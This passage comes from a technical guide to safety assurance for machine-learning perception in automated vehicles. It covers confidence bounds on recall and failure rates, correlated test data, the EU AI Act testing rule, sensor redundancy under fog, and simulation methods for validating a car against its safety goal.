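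Some of the requirements also measure the wrong thing. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, and a person reviews a random 20% of all labels and corrects the errors. The requirement on reviewing is met if x is below 20, but about 1.6% of all labels are still wrong. A limit on the error rate that reviewers find would be more useful. The overlap score has a similar weakness. If the track beyond 300 metres makes up 1% of the track's pixels, a model that never detects it can still score 99%. A fast train may need more than 300 metres to stop.

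### When synthetic images can stand in for real ones

Synthetic images are useful for finding possible weaknesses. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of traffic signs, the share of stop signs that their model missed rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. This is a good reason to collect real images of signs in snow, but 32.6% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real snow, because a model can also fail on artificial images that don't resemble anything on the road. Sahu and Carlan regard a drop in performance as the mark of good test data, but any sufficiently damaged image would meet that standard. When they altered images to produce unusual patterns of neuron activity, the model missed 98.3% of stop signs. They leave open whether synthetic data can replace real test data.

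Rare events are the usual reason for using a simulator, and Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues recommend simulation for them. Reis and colleagues rate simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, and real driving as somewhat better, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. The two views are compatible because a simulator can produce many versions of a rare event that someone has thought of, but events that nobody has thought of can also occur in real driving.

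Before estimating a failure rate from synthetic images, a team has to show that the model fails on them as it does on real ones. Similar average scores are weak evidence, because a detector might miss five of 100 pedestrians in real images and five different ones in simulated copies of the same scenes. The team should compare results scene by scene in each condition. As Schnitzer and colleagues point out, the two sets must also match in weather and other content. This comparison is possible only where real images exist, which is where the team needs synthetic ones least. If the team has real images of light fog but not dense fog, agreement in light fog makes the simulated result for dense fog more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

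Synthetic images are less of a problem in training. A team can train on any that help, as long as it measures the result on real images.

### No formula from a failure rate to a training set

If a detector may miss one pedestrian in 1,000, engineers can use statistics to work out roughly how many pedestrians the test set needs and how accurate their labels must be. But no accepted formula gives the number of umbrellas that the training set must contain, or how much imbalance is tolerable. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude from their survey that it is still unclear how biased data, shifts in the data or poor data quality affect safety.

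Standards do not fill this gap. According to BSI, IEC PAS 63621, a 2026 specification for medical devices, requires organisations to define a data quality model but relies on other standards for detailed metrics. ISO/IEC 5259-2 contains such metrics but no thresholds. Jung and colleagues found that their scores fell along with a model's performance as they added errors to its data. This supports using the scores as a warning but does not show how to convert a score into a failure rate.

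A team can measure the relation for its own model. Suppose it trains the detector with a quarter, half and all of its umbrella images, and the miss rate for people under umbrellas falls from 8% to 5% to 3%. Each doubling removes about 40% of the misses, so reaching 1% would take between four and five times as many images as the team has now. This is a reasonable initial data requirement, but the trend may flatten, and a different model may need more or fewer images, so the team has to treat the number as provisional until it has trained the model and measured the miss rate again.

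## Verifying that a model meets its targets

Once the team has trained the detector, testers measure its miss rate on the test set and compare it with the target. Another test set of the same size would give a slightly different result, so the testers must also estimate how far the true rate could be from the measured one.

### Why 910 detections in 1,000 do not show a recall of 0.90

Suppose the detector must have a recall of at least 0.90, and it finds 910 of 1,000 pedestrians, each in a separate and independent image. The measured recall is 0.91, but this may be due to luck, because a detector with a true recall of exactly 0.90 would find 910 or more in about 16% of such tests.

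Testers allow for luck with a one-sided 95% lower bound. If the true recall were below this bound, the detector would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well. For a measured recall r on n images, a good approximation is:

lower bound ≈ r − 1.645 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

This gives 0.895, and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.894. Both are just under 0.90, so the test does not show that the detector meets its target. For the test to show that, the detector would have had to find at least 916 pedestrians.

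With 2,500 images, a measured recall of 0.91 would be enough to pass. However, a detector with a true recall of 0.91 would score below that, and so fail, about half the time. The team would need about 7,400 images to give it a 90% chance of passing. A detector with a true recall of 0.93 would have the same chance with about 750, so improving the detector may take less work than enlarging the test.

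The calculation changes if the 1,000 images come from 50 scenes, with 20 images of each. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detector always finds or misses everything in a scene together. For n images in groups of m:

equivalent number of independent images = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 images are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 95, independent ones, and the lower bound on recall falls to about 0.85. The team needs more scenes, because taking more images of the same ones hardly helps. As m grows, each scene's contribution approaches 1 ÷ ρ, which is two independent images here, so 50 scenes can never count as more than 100. If the team does not know the correlation, it can repeatedly draw 50 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate recall each time. The spread of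 the results shows the uncertainty in recall.

### Six million demands without a failure

BMW's limit for the blocked lane was 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per demand. With a limit this small, the best result a team can hope for is usually a test with no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

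(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which is called the rule of three. For p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, n is six million demands without a failure. At one blocked lane every 50 hours, the test would take 300 million hours of driving, and each failure would make it longer.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Demands needed to show 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
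|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 12.6 million |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 21.0 million |

A system that only just meets the limit has only a 5% chance of getting through the six-million-demand test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. If the team retrains the model after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier results are for a different model.

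A Bayesian calculation seems to need only two million demands. It starts by assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates this assumption with the test results. After k failures in n demands, the mean of the updated distribution is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), the cautious estimate BMW's framework used for its three sensor channels. With no failures in two million demands, the mean is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

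But on the same assumption, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is higher than this mean. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team again needs six million demands. The mean is the probability that the next demand will fail, so it suits a forecast of average harm, but the team needs the upper bound to claim that the system meets its limit. In BMW's voting example, the three means gave a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Using the 95% upper bound for each channel gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times as much, although it is pessimistic to assume that all three channels are at their bounds at once.

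### Pai's 26,393 samples

For the no-entry signs, Pai calculates how many images the team needs to measure a miss rate near 10%. The model may miss at most 10% of images in the test and 12.4% in use. Pai takes half of this gap, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance ε, and accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate is off by more than that. A result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples:

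n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²) = 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 after rounding up

Pai acknowledges that this number is pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution, so it must cover the most variable case, a miss rate of 50%. When the miss rate is 10%, the measured rate varies much less from test to test. The normal approximation to the binomial, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800 samples for the same ε and δ.

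Pai's choice of δ also raises the number of samples needed. Pai sets δ at 0.001 to match the safety target of one failure in 1,000 flight hours, but δ is the chance that the test misleads the team, and there is no reason for it to equal a failure rate. With a one-sided confidence of 95%, the normal approximation needs only about 1,700 samples. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number, so Hoeffding's inequality would require about 106,000.

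All these numbers are for independent samples. If the images came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the team would need about 277,000 of them to match 26,393 independent ones. Pai also suggests using the formula to size the training set, but as given, the formula is valid only for images that had no influence on the model, because training selects a model that does well on the training images.

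### Discounting a measured recall

A confidence bound accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to include other sources of uncertainty in the same figure. They trained a network to classify German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test images, a recall of 98%. A car on a motorway might have to hand control back to the driver at such a sign.

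They use Subjective Logic, which divides a claim's support into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = hits ÷ (images + 2) = 0.975

disbelief = misses ÷ (images + 2) = 0.021

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (images + 2) = 0.004

These three numbers correspond to the same distribution as the Bayesian calculation above. Herd and Burton give 95.6% as the lower end of the distribution's 95% interval and suggest using that figure as the recall.

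Next they account for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence matches its results. They express calibration as a second opinion with a belief of 0.995. They then discount the recall by multiplying the belief and disbelief in it by 0.995 and moving the remainder into uncertainty. This widens the interval and reduces its lower end to 94%.

Recalculating from the paper's formulas reveals two errors. The intervals labeled 95% are 99% intervals, and correct 95% intervals would begin at about 96.2% and 95.0%. The paper also gives the uncertainty about calibration as 0.0002, but its formula gives 2 ÷ 482, or about 0.004. Correcting both errors leaves the final figure at about 94%, because their effects nearly cancel out.

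The calibration step is harder to justify than the arithmetic. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias recall, but the test has already counted those misclassifications as misses. If a badly calibrated network recognises 470 of 480 signs, those 470 are still correct. Calibration matters more if another part of the car uses the confidence score, for example to decide between two sensors.

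Gaps in the test data are a better reason for a discount. Herd and Burton estimate that if the data covered 99% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower end would be 91%, and at 90% coverage it would be 70%. But this estimate treats every missing combination alike, whether the car meets it daily or once in ten years. They say further work must establish how well these intervals match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the discounted figure is useful as a warning that 98% is optimistic, but a team should not use it to calculate collisions per hour.

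### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which uses fault trees to divide a target, also proposes a way to check the model's share. The method relies on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the model will meet in use. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
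2. Estimate from operating data how likely an input is to fall in each cell.
3. Run the model on random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's share of errors by the cell's probability, and add up the results.

An ordinary test checks the model only on the recorded inputs. This method also checks small variations of them, because a tiny change to an image can change a neural network's output.

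In the paper's running example, a model sorts points in a square into two classes, and the square is divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates is 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how common its inputs are raises the average to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

Both figures are far below the model's error on the test data, which is 1.8%. This is suspicious because the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, in which case the test error and the weighted rate should estimate the same thing. A likely cause is the treatment of cells that contain no data. The correct label for such a cell is unknown, so the method uses the label that the model gives most often in it. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts no failures. For example,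 if the data include nobody under an umbrella, a pedestrian detector could miss everyone under an umbrella without the method counting a failure. The method's 97.5% upper bound is only 0.2% above the weighted estimate in relative terms, because it covers sampling error but not errors in the assumed labels.

Photographs have too many possible pixel values to divide into cells like this. The method instead compresses each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimates frequencies from those, and tests a random selection of cells. The paper lists seven assumptions that the method makes. A team should weight only conditions for which it has correctly labelled images, and treat any condition without data as untested.

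### Allowing for use outside the tested conditions

A test on German roads provides no evidence about how the car will behave if it crosses into France. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* combines test results with the risk of such untested conditions, using an invented stop-sign recogniser as its example. The recogniser may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of images, and the team must show this with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must therefore miss fewer than 149 without a warning. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of the images, because of the required confidence.

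The paper then adds the other considerations one by one. The last column shows how high the test's upper bound on the failure rate can be for the whole component to stay within 0.2%.

| Added consideration | Assumption | Highest permitted bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | The recogniser is only ever used where it was tested | 0.20% |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.05% of uses, and all of them fail | 0.15% |
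| A check that flags doubtful answers | It flags at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check for leaving Germany | It catches 49.5% of use outside the tested conditions | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels in the test set | 0.1% of labels, each hiding a miss | 0.15% |

Without the label errors, the calculation is:

P(unsafe miss) ≤ t × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper bound from the test, s is the share of use outside the tested conditions, d is the share of misses that the check flags, and g is the share of out-of-scope use that the GPS catches. Each check relaxes the requirement on the model by an amount that a reviewer can verify. Label errors tighten it a great deal, reducing the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64 when no other factors are considered.

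The least reliable number is s, because the team has to estimate it partly from expert judgement. Without the GPS check, use outside the tested conditions would take up the whole target if the true share were 0.2% instead of 0.05%. The paper recommends more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs but sensibly leaves their benefit out of the calculation, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions.

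The formula also needs a limit on false warnings, since a check that flagged every answer would catch all the misses. The limit of 149 misses holds only if the images are independent. If the 100,000 images showed 5,000 signs, with 20 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, the limit would fall to about 40. The paper names correlated data as a threat to the result but works out a correction only for wrong labels.

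### Testing each condition separately

The detector that missed one wheelchair user in eight had an average miss rate of only 1.15%. Each condition in which the car will drive, such as fog, therefore needs its own requirement and test.

The sample for each condition has to be large enough to support a conclusion. If a detector finds 38 of 40 pedestrians in fog, its measured recall is 95%, but the lower confidence bound is only about 85%. That sample is too small to show whether the detector meets a target of 90% in fog.

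Testing many conditions creates further errors, which depend on how the team uses the results. Suppose there are 20 conditions, each with its own images and a target of 0.90 at 95% confidence.

If the model must pass in all 20 conditions, a model that misses its target in any one of them still has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however many conditions there are. But requiring 20 passes also makes a good model more likely to fail. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 has a 90% chance of passing one test with about 240 images, but only a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests with 240 images each. For a 90% chance of passing them all, the team needs about 500 images per condition, or 10,000 altogether.

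If the team instead keeps whichever conditions the model passes and excludes the rest from the operational design domain, it can keep conditions where the model misses the target but passed by luck. Suppose the true recall is just below 0.90 in all 20. Each condition has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of conditions, so each test has to reach 99.75% confidence. Alternatively, the team can use new images to retest the conditions that passed.

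Analysts may also search the results for weak spots that nobody listed beforehand, such as pedestrians in red coats at dusk. If they test 200 such combinations at the 5% level, and the model actually does no worse than average on any of them, about ten will still look worse by chance. They should still follow up these findings, because a real weak spot could be dangerous, but they need to test the model on new images to tell which are real.

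### Reusing a test set

Choosing the best of many models on the same test set has a similar effect. Suppose developers make 50 versions of a detector, all with a true recall of 0.90, and test each on the same 1,000 images. Each version has about a 5% chance of finding the 916 pedestrians needed to pass. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 92%. Versions of one detector make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best version's score would still overstate its true recall.

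The development set exists to prevent this, but developers who have to compare several versions on the test set can correct for it. In Pai's formula, comparing 100 models means replacing δ with δ ÷ 100, which raises the number of samples needed from 26,393 to about 42,400. This correction works only if the developers finalize all 100 models before seeing any results. It doesn't work if they study the misses, retrain the model to remove them, and test it on the same images again. The images are then in effect part of the training data, and the team needs new ones for the final test.

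Adding images until the model passes is a subtler form of reuse. If testers check the bound after every 100 images and stop as soon as it exceeds 0.90, they give an inadequate model many chances to pass by luck. They should fix the number of images in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

### The testing rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this planning. Under Article 9(8), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They must test before the system goes on the market or into service, and earlier in development where appropriate.

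The word "prior" rules out choosing a metric after seeing which one gives the best score. But the article sets no failure rate, confidence level or sample size. On its wording alone, a developer could set a recall of 0.90 as the threshold, measure 0.91 on 1,000 images and claim to have passed. To make the threshold meaningful, the developer should also record these decisions before the test:

- the confidence level, and whether the target applies to the bound or to the measured value
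- the number of independent scenes, as well as the number of images
- the conditions that need their own tests, and the correction for testing several
- what happens after a failure, including where the new test images will come from

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's first annex, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

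Cars, aircraft and trains come under Section B, so Article 9(8) does not bind their manufacturers directly. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 102 to 109 instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. The EU's vehicle regulations could therefore impose a similar testing rule on road vehicles. The 2026 regulation also amends the EU's machinery regulation, so makers of industrial robots need to check that too.

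The rule does not cover every use of AI, even in Section A products. The amended Act defines a safety component more narrowly. According to the regulation's introductory text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops a lift door from closing on someone would qualify, but software that only predicts where the lift should wait would not. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection.

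Developers who follow harmonised standards, the EU's officially recognised technical standards, are presumed to comply with the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one such standard, on quality management. The others are still in development, so developers have no harmonised standard for choosing a probabilistic threshold or deciding how much evidence is needed to show that a model meets it.

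## Validating the whole system against the safety goal

Validation has to show that the complete car achieves the safety goal. The car can fail to do so even if verification has shown that the detector, the radar and the brakes each meet their requirements.

One reason is that the exposure figures may be wrong. If BMW's car meets a blocked lane every 10 hours instead of every 50, it will cause five times as many deaths as planned, even if every part works to specification.

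Failures may also coincide. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a calibration fault, which shifts the positions the sensors report relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy.

Pass/fail tests discard errors that are dangerous only in combination. At 60 km/h, a car that starts braking half a second after detection and decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, so a detection at 29 metres passes. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s², the same detection leads to a collision at about 30 km/h.

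Finally, the hazard may be one that nobody listed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method, acknowledges that no known method of searching for hazards can be claimed to be complete.

### Road testing alone

The most direct form of validation is to drive the finished car and count its accidents. This requires no estimate of exposure and no assumption about independence, and it includes hazards nobody listed. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggested that this method could be practical if testers counted crashes instead of deaths. A million miles would then be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the car crashes no more often than human drivers do. 100 cars could cover that in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

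Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. But a car that avoids minor bumps and occasionally hits a stopped vehicle at full speed could have an ordinary crash rate and a high death rate. Measuring deaths directly takes much longer. Fortune (2016) reports 32,028 road deaths in the United States in 2013 over about 3 trillion miles, or one per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet matches that rate takes about 280 million miles without a death, or 280 years for Bishop's fleet. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the distance needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the test has to show.

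Commercial fleets are much larger now than in 2016, but the test miles have to be driven with the version the company wants to release. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to the software can require new evidence, and that the tests expose other road users to the failures they are meant to find. Road testing is still useful for checking assumptions and finding unlisted hazards, but it cannot show on its own, before release, that the system meets the safety goal.

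### Finding what affects the sensors

BMW's alternative is to build a statistical model of each hazard scenario and simulate it. The model contains safety performance variables, which measure how far parts of the system fall short of perfect behaviour. In the blocked-lane scenario, each sensor channel has one such variable, the distance at which it locates the stopped vehicle accurately enough. Another variable describes braking errors.

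The team first looks for the factors that affect these variables. Experts list the candidates, and the team tests them on a track, recording the raw sensor data to run later versions of the software on the same encounters. The framework's example has four candidates: the stopped vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and shows an effect only for offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 runs and shows that the angle also has an effect.

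The formula used to generate this example's synthetic data explains the difference. The angle has no effect at 8 metres per second, but at 17 metres per second the car detects an angled vehicle much later. The first experiment varied the angle only at the low speed, so it could not have revealed this effect.

### Testing for dependence and fitting distributions

In the second step, the team draws a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Rain, for instance, has arrows to both detection distance and road friction. Even a factor with a weak effect belongs in the network if it affects several channels, because it can make them fail together.

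The team then fits a probability distribution to each variable. In one example, a regression on speed, offset and angle explains about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance, and the model treats the rest as random noise. The team should check whether this noise is correlated between channels. If the camera and the lidar both detect a vehicle unusually late in the same runs, the late detections share a cause that the model leaves out. A copula, a function that links separate distributions, can reproduce such a correlation even if nobody knows the cause.

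The extremes are the least certain part of these distributions. A thousand track tests can show that a curve fits ordinary encounters, but BMW's limit depends on much rarer ones. The vote among three channels helps by allowing each channel to miss about one vehicle in 2,450, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish even that rate.

### Why detection distance stays continuous

The framework keeps detection distance as a number because late braking can still reduce the harm. Under the two-of-three vote, the middle of the three distances determines when the car brakes. The collision speed is:

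collision speed = √(v² − 2 × a × d)

Here v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration, and d is the distance left when braking begins. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. For the car that needs 28 metres, the results are:

| Distance at which the second channel detects the vehicle | Collision speed |
|---|---|
| 30 m | None |
| 25 m | 24 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |
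| 15 m | 49 km/h |
| 8 m | 60 km/h |

A pass/fail limit at 28 metres would treat the last four rows alike. The team would overestimate the risk if it counted them all as full-speed collisions, and underestimate the risk if it counted only vehicles that the channels never detected.

Detection distances also make dependence between channels easier to measure. The 1,000 track tests produced only three misses, too few to tell whether misses coincide. But they also produced nearly 1,000 detection distances per channel, enough to reveal even a moderate correlation.

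### Simulating the blocked lane

For each simulated encounter, the computer first draws the conditions, such as the speed and the type of vehicle in the way. It then draws the detection distances for those conditions, calculates the collision speed, and converts it into a probability of injury using a model based on accident data. The estimated risk is the average of this probability over all encounters.

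In the framework's example, the probability that an encounter causes a severe or fatal injury, estimated from 100,000 encounters, is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all scenarios together. Complete misses account for at most a fifth of this risk, even if every one causes a severe injury, because the earlier calculation for the vote gave a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The rest comes from late detections and braking errors.

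The 95% interval extends about 19% either side of the simulated probability. It covers only the randomness of the simulation. Simulating more encounters would narrow the interval but would not correct a wrong exposure figure or a missing arrow in the network.

The simulation uses a simplified model of the car's software, which is fast enough to run millions of encounters. When the real software is ready, the team runs some of the same encounters through it and compares the results.

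### Fog that affects two channels

Fog can remove the benefit of redundancy, much as the hard-to-detect trailers did in the voting example. Suppose a car brakes for a stopped vehicle if either its camera or its lidar detects the vehicle, and the car is allowed to fail to brake in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Fog is present in 1% of encounters. The camera and lidar fail independently of each other in fog, and also when there is no fog.

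| | Clear | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lidar misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both miss | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 400 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the limit. A simulation that draws the weather first gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 70 times higher and 50 times the limit. In ten million simulated encounters, both channels would miss the vehicle about 250 times, nearly always in fog. The correlation between their misses is only 0.04, so a correlation that looks negligible can still make a redundant system exceed the limit.

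Adding a radar that works perfectly in fog would help only if it could trigger the brakes on its own, which BMW's voting rule does not allow.

Researchers disagree about how likely real sensors are to fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that, with independent channels, developers could show a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous mistakes per hour by testing each channel on about 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion. According to the paper, fog affects both camera and lidar but should cause different mistakes, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting phantom ones. However, in the fog-chamber measurements of *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), lidar range fell to 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. That is less than the 28 metres the car needs to stop from 60 km/h, so the lidar, like the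 camera, would fail to detect another vehicle in time.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found it hard to get the correlation between networks' errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and different architectures. If two channels each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same vehicle about once in 2,000, instead of once in a million if their misses were independent. The networks all used data from the same sensor, so the figure does not apply directly to a camera and a lidar. The result still shows that separate training data alone is weak evidence of independence.

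### Deciding what to change

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the estimated risk depends on. A local analysis changes one input slightly and recalculates the risk. A global analysis uses all the simulated encounters to find which inputs are associated with the injuries.

For the blocked lane, BMW's global analysis points to the car's speed, because a faster car detects the stopped vehicle later and takes longer to stop. More accurate braking control would hardly help. The team rejects a lower top speed because it would make the system unavailable too often, and keeps the filtering delay in the sensors because it prevents false braking. Fleet data show that vehicles stop between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested. The team therefore limits how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane, and uses a local analysis to choose the limit.

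In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), failures of the driving policy account for most of the accident risk, and perception failures contribute little. This result depends on the model's assumptions that perception seldom fails and that it seldom fails in the same situation as the driving policy. A team should repeat the analysis with a stronger dependence between the two kinds of failure before deciding that perception needs no more work.

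In the fog case, the team has four ways to respond:

- **Move budget from other scenarios.** With BMW's figures for exposure and fatal collisions, the simulated failure rate means 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, five times the human rate for all scenarios. No other scenarios have that much to give.
- **Tighten the model targets.** Each channel would have to miss at most one vehicle in 143 in fog, instead of one in 20.
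- **Collect data.** If the miss rate of one in 20 comes from two misses in 40 foggy tests, its 95% upper bound is about 15%. The risk depends on the product of the two miss rates, so it could be nine times higher. More foggy tests are therefore worth more than a better count of foggy days.
- **Narrow the operating conditions.** The car would have to avoid 98% of its encounters in fog, which requires a reliable way to recognise fog.

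A combination may be easier. If each channel improves to one miss in 50 in fog and the car avoids 80% of foggy encounters, the failure rate falls to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still 1.6 times the limit. The team can make up the difference if other scenarios are far enough below their shares of the allowed failure rate. The team then has to write the new shares into the requirements and run the simulation again.

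### Whether the simulation matches the road

BMW's simulation draws detection distances from distributions fitted to track tests instead of using camera images, so its validity depends on whether dummy vehicles on a track are as hard to detect as real ones on a motorway. Artificial weather raises the same issue. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers must compare simulated rain with real data for the task in question, even if they can control and repeat it.

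Other simulators generate the sensor data themselves. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that these can be easier than reality, which gives engineers false confidence, or can produce failures of their own, which leads engineers to look for defects the car doesn't have. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Nearly all reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 used more than one of four kinds of metric: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images look cannot show whether the simulator predicts collisions. For the blocked lane, the team should stage the same encounters on the track and in the simulator, then compare the detection distances and collision speeds.

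### Generating rare scenarios

Ordinary random simulation wastes most of its runs on safe encounters. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. In the fog case, the team could simulate fog in half of the encounters instead of 1%, and count each foggy failure as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Among 100,000 runs, about 125 would fail in fog and count as 2.5 failures, which gives the correct rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With ordinary simulation, the estimate would be based on only two or three failures.

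Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one encounter in ten brings the car within ten metres of another vehicle, and one in ten of those brings it within five, the probability of coming within five metres is one in 100. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters.

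Some methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A reinforcement-learning search that rewarded likely errors that led to a crash caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a generative model trained on the most dangerous errors caused them in about 3%.

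Both methods search for errors that cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the crash rate per cut-in, under the assumed errors. The searches are more useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues classed four of the generative model's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and the other five as failures of the planner.

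The other drivers in a simulation also have to behave realistically. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that traffic models trained mostly on normal driving tend to reproduce normal driving, and that repeating the few dangerous recordings too often makes the models overfit. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that retrieves real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

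Language models can suggest scenarios that engineers have not listed. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one model write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and another criticise them. The robot failed more often in the 512 scenarios tested than in randomly generated ones. But the models could only arrange obstacles and numbered tiles in a circular room, so they could not have discovered a hazard such as a wet floor.

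### What driving logs leave out

Recorded driving can supply exposure figures and test the simulation's predictions if the logs are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record each failure of a safety monitor but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence that results from any starting belief consistent with the assessor's evidence.

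If the log contains no failures, leaving out the type of failure makes no difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. With the type of failure recorded, it needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times the estimate from the analysis without types. Under a weaker starting assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough. An assessor who thinks a good monitor might never miss anything has to treat a single miss as strong evidence that this monitor is not good.

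These figures come from the most sceptical beliefs that the evidence allows, and the reliability targets are illustrative, so the factor of 1,000 is not a forecast for a real car. It is still worth recording whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm, because this takes little effort compared with driving the miles. If old logs don't include the failure type, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest resulting confidence.

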